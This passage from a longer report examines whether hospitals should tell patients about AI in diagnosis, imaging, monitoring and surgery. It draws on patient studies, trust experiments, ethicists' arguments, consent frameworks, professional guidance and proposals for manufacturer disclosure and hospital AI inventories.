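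In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025), 42 US patients typed their answers in online discussion groups that each ran over two days. The researchers described four AI tools to them: a smartwatch that records the heart's rhythm, a stethoscope that classifies murmurs, and two systems that monitor patients after a heart attack or an operation. Participants tended to want disclosure when AI played a critical part in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring, but could do without it for scheduling and routine notifications. One participant wanted to know about AI in monitoring so that they would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

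Participants agreed much less about consent. Some wanted to give it every time AI analysed their data, and others thought a single broad consent would do. One "could not care less" and partly expected doctors to use AI without asking. Two thirds (28 of 42) rated it important to hear about *every* use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the exceptions they made for scheduling. People seem to want more disclosure when asked a general question than when asked about particular cases.

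A similar split appears in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 interview study about cardiac care. Some patients wanted reassurance that the technology was safe and certified. One wanted only to know whether the result was good or bad. Some participants expected that nobody would need to mention AI once it was a fully ordinary part of care.

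Studies like these can't show how common each view is, because the groups are small and 34 of the 42 heart-care participants had at least a bachelor's degree. But they do help to interpret the large surveys, because the man who mentioned a plumber might well have told a pollster that being informed was "somewhat" important.

### AI on the screen during a colonoscopy

In nearly all of this research, participants have to imagine the AI. The Danish study *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Krogsgaard and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, and one of the few about AI in equipment. The researchers interviewed 20 people who had undergone a colonoscopy with GI Genius, a Medtronic system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. The patients could watch the same screen. Staff had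 told each of them about the AI, either just before or during the procedure.

Some of the patients hadn't particularly noticed the AI or didn't remember hearing about it. One said he would never have noticed anything if nobody had mentioned it. Sedation may be part of the reason, since 14 of the 20 had received midazolam, which can impair memory, and the interviews took place four weeks later on average. Many were also frightened or uncomfortable at the time. A hospital that tells patients about the AI only at the bedside may therefore meet its duty to disclose without the patients remembering anything.

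The patients disagreed about what the hospital should have done. One wanted the invitation letter to warn people that they might be "taken into this room where there's no turning back". Some thought written information would let patients opt out, but many did not think patients should have that choice, because they saw the AI as part of a standard procedure that was voluntary. Another patient said, "I don't ask who made the knife the surgeon uses to cut." A third cared about the AI if it led to overtreatment or affected whether the doctor removed tissue, which is close to the concept of material information in consent law.

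They did agree that any notice should be short. One suggested five lines, and another proposed calling the system "a machine with pattern recognition" to avoid alarming older people.

The researchers didn't invite anyone whose examination had revealed a suspected cancer, because GI Genius isn't designed for cancers. The sample therefore leaves out some of the patients who might feel most strongly, and nobody in it had to wonder whether the software had missed something serious. The study also had no comparison group of patients whom staff hadn't told about the software.

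### Which facts matter to people

Hospitals could disclose other facts besides the use of AI. *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (Park, 2024) examined which facts people would find important when deciding on a procedure. In June 2022, 1,000 South Korean adults each read five invented scenarios online. A doctor recommended either a needle biopsy for possible thyroid cancer or open surgery for possible pancreatic cancer. In one scenario a radiologist had read the scan for the doctor, and in the other four an AI tool had. Participants then rated the importance of each piece of information from 1 to 7.

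In the biopsy scenarios with a commonly used tool of average accuracy, people rated the fact that the doctor had used AI at 5.66 on average, and the fact that the doctor had consulted a radiologist at 5.38. Scores were higher for whether the doctor and the AI agreed (5.92) and how well the AI performed (5.87). The possibility of a diagnosis without AI scored lowest of the AI items, at 5.55, so people valued knowing about the tool slightly more than avoiding it. Side effects of the biopsy scored 6.19.

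Park's main argument for disclosure is that the use of AI scored about the same as the short-term effects of the procedure, which doctors already tell patients about and which scored 5.68 when no AI was involved. Park reasons that if those effects are important enough to mention, the use of AI should be mentioned too.

This argument would also require doctors to tell patients when they consult a radiologist, which scored only 0.3 points below short-term effects. Doctors don't normally treat that as something they must disclose before a biopsy. Nearly every item scored between 5 and 6.2, which suggests that people call most medical information important when they give up nothing by doing so. The difference between the ratings for AI and the radiologist is more informative, because the same people rated both under the same conditions. It is small but consistent across most items. Strangely,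 people's ratings of the AI information did not change reliably when the scenario described the tool as far more accurate than an average radiologist.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For each pair, participants had to pick the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each fact on the label added to the probability of a device being chosen.

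| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A health professional checks the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| What the AI adds to usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
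| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Patients gave a lot of weight to regulatory approval, which American courts have mostly said doctors need not discuss. Patients may overestimate what it shows, since US clearance usually rests on a device's similarity to an older product. External validation, which means testing a model on patients from outside the group used to develop it, made little difference to them, although a specialist would probably ask about it early. A label that lists only the facts patients respond to would omit some of the best predictors of whether a device will work for them.

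The participants were volunteers from a research registry, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. They were also choosing a watch, which patients can decide not to wear, but patients have no such control over the software in a hospital's CT scanner.

### What telling people does to trust

Several experiments have found that people think less of a doctor who uses AI. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, recruited 1,762 US adults online in June 2024 and described the same doctor to all of them, with average experience and expertise. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, and then measured the intention to seek the doctor's help on a scale from 0 to 1:

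- The description didn't mention AI: 0.50.
- The doctor did not use AI at all: 0.63.
- The doctor used AI to a moderate extent: 0.34.
- The doctor used AI extensively: 0.30.

The researchers report a large overall effect (a standardised coefficient of −0.45) that held across age, sex, education and political party. But that figure compares the two AI groups with the other two combined, including the people who read that the doctor avoided AI altogether. The fall from 0.50 to 0.34 or 0.30, which is still substantial, is the better guide for a hospital deciding whether to tell patients about AI or say nothing.

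The wording matters more, because participants read that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" when evaluating symptoms and deciding on treatments. Many people would hesitate to see a doctor who looked up their symptoms in a general chatbot, but might feel differently about a scanner that uses AI to take clearer pictures.

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) reports smaller effects from a study that named no product. In January 2025, the researchers showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One version didn't mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 out of 5 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. Compared with the version that didn't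 mention AI, those are drops of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. People also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic.

The differences among the three kinds of AI were too small to be statistically reliable. This seems to conflict with the Pew results, in which people cared far more about being told about AI in diagnosis than in scheduling. Perhaps a brief mention of AI in an advertisement prompts a general reaction, and people distinguish between uses only when asked.

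Other people react this way too. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI, largely because using it seemed less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI.

The effect may be weaker when patients have something besides the label to judge. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Anand Chowdhury and colleagues at Duke University asked patients to assess replies to medical messages. Patients preferred AI-drafted replies to clinician-written ones. Their satisfaction fell when they learned that AI was involved, but not by much, and it stayed high. Chowdhury concluded that disclosure "won't alienate patients", according to Healio's *Reassuring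 findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025).

In a follow-up, participants preferred the shortest notice offered: "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools." Like the Danish patient's "machine with pattern recognition", it may appeal partly because it avoids the word "AI". A hospital in Texas probably couldn't rely on this notice, because state law requires disclosure that AI is in use.

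An existing relationship with a doctor could also soften the reaction. Most of the heart-care participants told Stroud and colleagues that their opinion of their own physician wouldn't change, and some said they would think more highly of one who kept up with technology. People generally overestimate how consistent they will be, so this isn't strong evidence against the experiments. But a patient sent for a scan by a doctor she has known for ten years may react differently from someone reading an advertisement.

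### Whether the information would change a decision

Patients may want to know that AI is involved in their care even if knowing would not change their decisions. A woman having a CT scan might want to be told about the software that ranks her images, and be annoyed if she found out later, but still have the scan because she needs to know whether she has a clot in her lung. A survey that records her wish to be told does not show whether the information would change any of her decisions, which is what a court asks when a patient claims damages.

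Survey respondents were also not asked what they would give up to hear about AI. In a real appointment, spending two minutes on software leaves two minutes less to discuss bleeding and infection.

Attitudes to AI in general don't predict decisions very well either. Before their interviews, Koshmanova and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 51 prostate cancer patients. Although 70.6% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, only 45.1% would want it used in their own, while 45.1% were uncertain and 9.8% said no. Disclosure could also make some patients keener on a procedure. In an earlier survey that Lagström and colleagues cite, 65.2% of patients referred for a colonoscopy said they would prefer a doctor who used AI assistance.

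The experiments come closer to measuring decisions, but the decisions are hypothetical. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 experiment about the diagnosis of a rash, acknowledges that preferences in online surveys might not match what people do. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* (2024) randomised a consent form, but it asked its 200 participants to imagine that they had acute gastritis, and those in the consent group only read that a hospital had given them a form. None of these studies counted patients who turned down real care after learning about AI.

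A randomised trial in a hospital could test how patients respond when told that their scan uses AI. Patients due for a scan would receive either the usual consent form or the same form with one added sentence, such as "This scanner uses AI to reduce noise in the image." A third group's form would instead mention an equally technical feature that doesn't use AI, to show whether patients were reacting to AI or to any unfamiliar detail. The hospital would have to offer a scan with the AI switched off so that patients had an alternative. Researchers would record how many patients asked for that alternative, postponed the scan or refused it, and test a few days later what they remembered.

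Recruiting patients for such a trial looks feasible, since a medical student surveyed outpatients on a tablet just before their CT or MRI scans in summer 2024 for *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. The main difficulty is the number of patients needed. If the sentence raised refusals from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still measure patients' questions, worry and recall.

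There is very little evidence on how patients react to AI in medical equipment. The experiments on trust concern a doctor with a chatbot, a doctor in an advertisement and a drafted message. Newer work, such as *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), still uses written scenarios about software that advises a doctor. The Danish colonoscopy study involves a real device, but only 20 patients. Studies of how patients react to AI that reconstructs images or filters an implant's alerts are hard to find.

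Surgical AI could matter more to patients than any of these. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the plan for an experiment on facial surgery, cites evidence that people trust AI least in surgery. In a study that Chen and Cui cite, 47.7% of people accepted AI-assisted neurosurgery and 17.7% accepted a fully automated operation. A navigation system counts as assistance, since the surgeon still holds the instrument. It would be the hardest device to test in a trial, because a patient can refuse the software only if the surgeon is willing to operate without it.

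## Arguments over when patients should be told

Most people say they want to know when a doctor uses AI in their care, but a doctor doesn't necessarily wrong them by not telling them. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects what he calls the disclosure thesis, the claim that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients about the AI they use and are at fault if they don't. He describes this as the standard view among ethicists but finds all four main arguments for it unconvincing. He leaves open whether telling patients might still be wise or generous.

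### Risks the patient doesn't expect

Doctors warn patients about serious risks, and AI can add some that a patient wouldn't expect. A model that worked well where it was trained may do much worse in another hospital, or deteriorate as the patients or scanners change. It may miss more disease in some ethnic groups than in others. The doctor may not notice these errors, because she can't see how the model reached its answer and because people tend to watch automated systems less closely over time. Some ethicists also worry about adversarial attacks, in which someone makes the software misread an image by changing it too subtly for a person to see.

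Hatherley dismisses the attacks as a reason to tell patients. He argues that the most likely motive is insurance fraud, that simple software can detect most altered images, and that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, which has shut down operating theatres and harmed people. He takes unreliable and biased models more seriously but thinks telling patients is the wrong remedy. A hospital can first run a new model on its own patients without showing clinicians the results, and it should limit the model's role or leave it switched off if it does badly. Asking patients to accept the risk instead takes responsibility away from the people who could fix the problem. He also points out that doctors have their own biases, which nobody expects them to list before treating someone.

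That doesn't deal with the risk that remains after a hospital has done its best. Surgeons still warn patients about infection even though their teams sterilise the instruments. Many hospitals also do less than Hatherley recommends, and use predictive models they haven't tested on their own patients. The comparison with biased doctors isn't exact either, because a doctor can rarely state her own error rate for Black women, but a hospital can measure a program's. A Black patient could reasonably want to know that figure. These points support telling patients about a known weakness, but they give a doctor little reason to mention AI that works well for everyone.

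### A right to refuse

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, which they can't exercise unless they know AI is being used. The weak form of this right covers only work that AI does entirely by itself, while the strong form covers any use of AI. Only the strong form would oblige doctors to disclose decision support, which always involves a clinician. Ploug and Holm base the right on people's freedom to act on rational concerns about the future. They consider a concern rational if the person can explain it consistently and it fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. For example, a patient might accept that the software reads scans well but object to a few companies monopolising diagnosis.

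Hatherley thinks this right would cover far too much. Americans have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers hold down costs by controlling which doctors and treatments patients can use, but that doesn't give patients a right to refuse every practice connected with it. Hospitals would also have to keep duplicate equipment, with and without AI, using money they could spend on other care. Ploug and Holm accept that where AI is everywhere, patients might only be able to demand less of it, which Hatherley thinks severely weakens their case.

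But the managed-care example also supports the case for disclosure. A patient who dislikes managed care can usually find out whether her insurance plan uses it, and can sometimes choose another, but a patient who dislikes AI can't look for a hospital that uses less of it if hospitals don't disclose where they use it. A right to know is much easier to honour than a right to refuse, and most of Hatherley's objections don't defeat it. But if a patient's concern is about monopolies rather than her own body, a list on the hospital's website would probably satisfy it without a conversation with her doctor.

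### Information that would change a decision

Jessica Findley and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fact is probably material if many patients would change their decision on hearing it. They thought the use of AI was such a fact, because hype and alarm have given many people strong feelings about it. If they are right, a doctor who doesn't disclose the use of AI hasn't obtained valid informed consent.

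Hatherley borrows Cohen's point that doctors don't list the lectures, articles and past patients behind their advice. He also denies that surveys can settle what doctors must disclose. He argues that in a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment if they learned their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He adds that researchers have found distrust of algorithms but haven't shown that people distrust doctors who use them. He considers the distrust of algorithms irrational because people often reject ones that outperform humans, so a *reasonable* patient wouldn't share it.

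Newer experiments have partly filled the gap in the evidence since Hatherley wrote. People in them were less willing to see a doctor who used AI, although none was turning down real treatment. Hatherley is right that a preference alone doesn't make a fact material, but the accuracy of a doctor's software, unlike her sexuality, affects the quality of the treatment. He is also too quick to call the distrust irrational. It is irrational to reject a program that has proved better than the alternative, but patients seldom have such proof. The FDA's public summaries often give no performance figure, and it is prudent to hesitate over software with no published accuracy.

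### Values built into software

Some programs favour one outcome over another, and the patient may have different priorities. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritised treatments likely to lengthen a patient's life over those likely to improve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses to control blood sugar, at some risk of making it dangerously low. Any program that flags patients needs a threshold, and whoever sets it decides how many false alarms to accept for each case caught.

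On *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a podcast from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania describes setting such a threshold. His team's algorithm estimates which cancer patients are likely to die within six months, so that doctors can talk to them earlier about the care they want. The team chose the threshold after consulting physicians, nurse practitioners and similar staff. In a randomised trial, the algorithm more than quadrupled the rate of these conversations. A patient might be glad of the conversation and still want to know what prompted it. Parikh prefers to treat the prediction like an X-ray or a laboratory result, as one piece of information among many.

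Hatherley also argues that doctors don't have to tell patients when they use AI. The doctor still discusses the options with the patient, so the value judgements built into the software don't have to replace the patient's own. Medical books contain value judgements too, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks they studied. Some ethicists argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque model can't explain why she diagnosed one condition and not another. Hatherley doubts this, but says that even if it were true, disclosure wouldn't help, because the doctor would still have no explanation beyond the AI's output.

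He seems right about opacity. His answer about values works only if the clinician knows which values the software contains, as he acknowledges. With embedded AI, she may not know that there is any software. If she does know the values, telling the patient "this program puts longer life ahead of comfort" would help more than "I used AI".

Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate with heart failure, gives a different reason for disclosure on the same podcast. She sees herself as a partner in her care, and tells doctors who decide things without her that they are "disavowing the importance of my role in my own care". Her argument would apply even if the software never made a mistake. It explains well why secrecy can hurt people, but it doesn't help a hospital decide how much to disclose, because Chauhan says nobody can give her too much knowledge and many patients would disagree.

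### Shifting the blame

Hatherley also warns that a duty to disclose could harm patients. If a hospital installs a poorly tested program and tells patients about it, the hospital or the manufacturer might use that notice as a defence when something goes wrong. A doctor who uses such programs carelessly could also appear to have done her duty by mentioning each one.

Legally, a patient's acceptance of a risk doesn't excuse negligence, and a surgeon who carelessly follows a bad path on a screen can be liable regardless of what was in the consent form about AI. But most injured patients never sue, and one who remembers signing a form about AI may be less likely to complain, so the form's wording matters. A patient who reads "This scanner uses AI, and a radiologist is responsible for your report" knows whom to hold to account, while "AI can make mistakes, and you accept this" moves the blame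 to her.

Not telling patients about the software also protects hospitals, because patients who don't know it was used have no reason to ask whether it failed. Hatherley's warning is a good argument against notices that ask patients to accept faulty AI, but a weaker one against telling them that AI is being used.

### When AI takes part in the treatment

Hatherley limits his argument to decision-support systems whose models don't keep learning after release. He leaves out treatment-delivery systems, such as surgical robots that use machine learning.

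Some of his reasoning would still apply to them. A hospital shouldn't use a navigation system that often misplaces instruments, whatever it tells patients. But much of his case depends on a doctor who weighs the software's output against her other knowledge and then talks to the patient. During an operation, the patient may be unconscious and the surgeon may have seconds to decide. Software that changes how the anatomy looks to the surgeon also isn't much like an article she has read. *Surgery is Thinking*, a paper on surgery and cognitive neuroscience, discusses AI that influences what a surgeon perceives and suggests that she could be liable for failing to realise that it had misled her.

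His objection about duplicate equipment is also weaker here, because a surgeon can often do the same operation without the AI guidance or refer the patient to a colleague who is comfortable operating without it.

Some equipment that doesn't deliver treatment raises the same difficulty, because doctors can't weigh information they never see, such as the MRI picture without noise reduction or the alerts that a heart monitor's filter removed. Hatherley's picture of a clinician considering advice fits the flagging software but not the MRI scanner, the surgical navigation system or the heart monitor.

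### Sutures, overload and missing alternatives

Clinicians tend to object to disclosure on practical grounds. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports on focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston, where the bioinformatician who asked about permission for sutures also wondered whether an on-call doctor who looks something up at night must disclose it, since not looking it up might be more dangerous. Nicolas Terry, a law professor, makes a similar point on the Petrie-Flom Center podcast. Borrowing a joke from Monty Python, he says a modern hospital is full of "machines that go ping", and presumably nobody has to explain the risks of each one.

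These are good reasons not to ask permission for every tool, but they are less persuasive against telling patients in a sentence that AI will be used, which doesn't let them overrule the surgeon. Sutures also suit the argument because surgeons choose them, know them well and have used them for a very long time, while AI in the operating room is much less familiar. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, a survey about robotic surgery, 79.2% of surgeons said they never used AI tools during operations, though some may have used embedded AI without realising it. Incontinence mesh is a harder comparison for the argument, because it too was just a material for carrying out a named operation, and some women didn't know they had it.

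Doctors in the Texas groups also feared overwhelming patients, and one expected to spend most of the time with patients explaining AI. An ethicist in the groups also wanted patients to hear about a model's possible bias and its influence on their care, which would take even longer. A one-line notice doesn't entirely solve this problem. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues point out in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* that a patient who agrees to "AI" without knowing what it means hasn't made an informed choice, so a doctor who raises the subject should be ready to answer questions.

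The overload objection is strongest against telling patients about every use of AI. A surgeon could easily find time to discuss one navigation system, and patients in the Danish colonoscopy study wanted only a short notice. But if the consent form also lists noise reduction, automatic measurements and dictation software, patients will probably skip the whole list, including the item that matters.

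Hospitals sometimes have no alternative to offer patients who object to AI. A physician in the Texas groups couldn't think of a way for users to turn some models off, and asked whether a patient who objected would have to go without care. Other participants proposed telling patients about AI without letting them opt out, along the lines of what they called the "Gale Model".

Telling patients that AI is involved can be useful even when no alternative is immediately available. A patient who needs a routine scan could book it somewhere else, or ask whether a second radiologist could read it. A patient who knows that software filters her heart monitor's alerts may phone the clinic when she feels faint, instead of assuming that the clinic would have called if something were wrong. A patient who arrives with a suspected stroke can do none of these things, and hearing about AI might only frighten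 her.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Hospitals often say that a clinician checks the AI, so patients need not worry about it. *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), from the surgical newsletter STITCHES, summarises a 2026 experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy* in which Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested this kind of checking. They showed 19 surgeons still images from 20 moments in robotic gallbladder operations, with suggested incisions drawn on them. The suggestions looked like AI output but were mock-ups, and some were deliberately wrong.

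The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, so they could tell them apart only to some extent. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right. If that figure covers every suggestion, about 160 suggestions were correct, and a surgeon who accepted everything would have been right about 69% of the time. Checking was still useful because the surgeons rejected 28 wrong incisions, and making a bad cut is usually worse than ignoring good advice.

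The surgeons may have been less careful than usual because they weren't operating on a patient. They also couldn't move the camera or feel the tissue. On the other hand, about three in ten of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which should have made them suspicious. Surgeons might be less wary of an AI that is nearly always right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made similar mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

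Doctors sometimes make the same error without AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. But doctors who didn't see the suggestion also gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference could be due to chance. Some cases are hard for both people and software. STITCHES doesn't report how often the surgeons would have picked a bad incision unaided, so the 43 errors can't all be attributed to the AI.

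Pathologists resisted bad advice much better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine's output, in only about 7% of cases. The pathologists had already formed an opinion and were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted it, even when the AI was right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The report also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

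AI can also make surgeons safer. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) had 20 surgeons watch video from stomach-cancer operations and draw where they would cut. When AI marked the pancreas and nearby blood vessels, the odds that expert judges rated a line unsafe were a quarter of those without it. Each surgeon drew a line without AI before seeing the same case with it, so the second look may explain some of the improvement. Most had also led very few of these operations. Still, the study used a real AI model, which showed the anatomy and left surgeons to decide where to cut.

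A clinician's check is a real but unreliable safeguard, and hospitals shouldn't use it as a reason not to tell patients about AI. Disclosure wouldn't necessarily prevent errors, because a surgeon doesn't become more alert when her patient knows about the software. Better testing of surgeons and software together would improve safety more, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* recommends judging the two as a team. Disclosure can correct a patient's belief that someone will always catch the software's mistakes, but a notice promising that "a doctor checks every result" could strengthen that belief.

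### Two frameworks compared

Few people in this debate want hospitals to disclose every use of AI or none. Mello, Char and Xu propose scoring each tool on the physical harm it could cause and on how far patients could act on the information. Hospitals would seek consent if both scores are high and notify patients if only one is. They had in mind tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI is rare in health care.

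Shaw and colleagues, writing in *Swiss Medical Weekly*, ask mainly who makes the decision. Patients implicitly consent to AI that informs a doctor, much as they accept other hospital technology, but must explicitly consent to AI that decides for itself. Their table gives examples from anaesthesia and internal medicine:

| Explicit consent | Implicit consent |
|---|---|
| A system that measures the depth of anaesthesia and sets the dose itself | A monitor that only measures the depth of anaesthesia |
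| A sedation robot that sets the dose | Software that predicts low blood pressure up to ten minutes ahead |
| A prediction of future atrial fibrillation from a normal heart tracing | A program that checks for drug interactions |
| A chatbot that takes the patient's history in place of a person | A tool that challenges the doctor's suspected diagnosis |

In the atrial fibrillation example, Shaw and colleagues require consent even though a doctor prescribes the treatment. Their reason is that the doctor has never seen the abnormal rhythm and can't verify the AI's prediction, yet the patient may take blood thinners for life and bleed more easily as a result. The need for consent therefore depends on whether the doctor can check the AI, not just on whether she prescribes the treatment.

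They also want a hospital to get explicit consent when it departs from standard use of AI, or when it sends patients' data to an outside company and data-protection law requires consent. Seeking consent is particularly important, they say, when doctors don't fully understand why a system makes its recommendations. They think such "black box" AI is currently unlikely in health care, but neural networks are common in medical devices and few doctors could explain an individual output. Taken literally, the black-box exception would cover much of the AI that they say needs no special consent.

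They also raise the possibility that if AI clearly improves care, a hospital that doesn't use it may have to tell patients so. For example, a radiology department might one day have to explain to patients why it doesn't use flagging software.

The two frameworks lead to different answers for some of the four devices. The table is an interpretation, because neither group of researchers scored the devices.

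| Device | Mello, Char and Xu | Shaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MRI scanner with AI noise reduction | Probably neither notification nor consent | Implicit consent |
| Software that flags urgent scans | Notification | Implicit consent, unless scans go to an outside company |
| Surgical navigation | Consent | Explicit consent while its use is not standard, implicit consent afterwards |
| Heart monitor with an AI alert filter | Notification or consent, if the framework covers it | Explicit consent |

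Under both the American and Swiss frameworks, patients need not be told about the AI in the MRI scanner, because a well-tested model should rarely hide disease, patients can do little with the information, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Under the American framework, patients should be told about the flagging software, because a delayed diagnosis of a blood clot can kill. The Swiss framework doesn't require this, because the radiologist reads every scan and the software only supports her.

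The largest disagreement is over surgical navigation. Both of the American scores are high because the possible harm is serious and a patient with weeks to prepare can ask for conventional surgery or see another surgeon. Shaw and colleagues would probably treat an overlay on a screen as support for the surgeon. A new system such as TESSA would still need explicit consent as a departure from standard practice, but once most hospitals had one, surgeons could stop asking for consent even if the risk to patients had not changed. The experiment with the 19 surgeons is a problem for this approach because it suggests that people can have the final decision and still approve most of a machine's mistakes.

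The Swiss framework is clearer for the heart monitor because the software alone determines which alerts the clinic doesn't see. Under the American framework, a missed abnormal rhythm could be serious, though the reports Reuters found mentioned no injuries. The patient could act on the information by choosing another monitor or reporting her symptoms. But it is doubtful whether the American framework applies, since no human oversees the alerts that the filter removes.

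The American framework seems better for surgery because it considers what could happen to the patient. However, it also scores whether patients can act on the information, which hospitals partly control. A hospital that offers no alternative to its AI lowers that score and may therefore owe its patients less disclosure. To avoid this, a hospital would have to score what patients could do if it made a reasonable effort to accommodate them.

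### What professional bodies say

Professional bodies have mostly given general advice. The AMA's 2023 principles on AI, which are separate from its opinion on informed consent, call for disclosure to physicians, patients or both when AI directly affects care or medical decisions. That would fairly clearly cover a surgical navigation system, but it is less clear whether it would cover an MRI scanner's noise reduction. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license US doctors, said in 2024 that doctors should be open about their use of AI. It left the hard cases to state boards, asking them to write guidelines on disclosure to patients that avoid unnecessary paperwork.

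Surgeons' organisations have paid more attention to safety and liability. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), published in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin*, discusses robots that have removed gallbladders without direct human control. The article is one surgeon's viewpoint, not College policy. If such robots reach ordinary patients, both frameworks would presumably require consent, because the machine would make decisions and could cause serious harm.

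Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, report that as of March 2025 the British codes of conduct for doctors, nurses and several other health professions didn't mention AI. The Society of Radiographers had written its own guidance on AI. Smith and Ives welcome that but want one set of guidance for all health professions, because separate rules could lead colleagues to act inconsistently. The radiographer who runs a CT scan, the radiologist who reads it and the family doctor who explains the result may belong to three professional bodies, and each could reasonably assume one of the others will mention the AI.

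## What disclosure would require of manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians

A surgeon can tell a patient in a few seconds that AI will help plan the operation. But first, the manufacturer has to state that the product contains AI, the hospital has to record where it uses the product, and someone has to decide which patients should be told. Parts of this process exist, but no hospital appears to have published a complete one for its scanners and surgical equipment.

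### A statement from the manufacturer

The manufacturer would publish a short record for each product in a form that a hospital's computers can read. The record would be linked to the device identifier that hospitals already scan, and would give:

- whether the product contains AI, and what the AI does;
- the software version that the record describes;
- known limits, such as groups of patients in whom the model is less accurate;
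- whether hospital staff can switch the AI off;
- what has changed since the previous version, and when.

Hospitals currently have to search manuals and public summaries for information about a device's AI, because the FDA's identifier database has no field for AI and the agency's advice on AI labelling is still a draft.

One possible format for disclosure is *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial standard from HL7, an organisation that sets rules for exchanging health records. Systems that follow it must attach the code AIAST to each piece of health data that AI produced or changed. They may also record the model's name and version, who reviewed the output, and a link to the model card.

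The code applies to data, not equipment. It could mark a measurement that software took from a scan, but a hospital couldn't use it to find out which scanners contain an AI model. It also doesn't show how much of an entry came from AI or whether a clinician checked it. If AI scribes draft most of a hospital's notes, most will carry the code, and readers will probably stop noticing it. A manufacturer could still reuse the part of the standard that describes a device, which has fields for the version and the model card.

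Hospitals also need to hear about updates. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), from KHI, a nonprofit research institute in Kansas, includes a contract clause requiring AI vendors to tell the hospital about material changes before making them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) also recommends advance notice. Its contributors included people from Philips and Boston Scientific, so at least some people at device companies seem to think advance notice is workable.

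Such clauses can fail for ordinary reasons. A purchasing department may leave the clause out because it doesn't think of a scanner contract as an AI contract. A company may regard a retrained model as a routine improvement rather than a "material" change. The notice may go to the engineer who services the scanner, who has no reason to pass it on to anyone who talks to patients.

### An inventory that covers rooms and scanners

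The hospital would combine these records into an AI inventory. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published governance playbooks in May 2026. The first step in CHCANYS's *CHAI AI Governance Playbook* (2026), a summary for community health centres, is to list the AI tools already in use.

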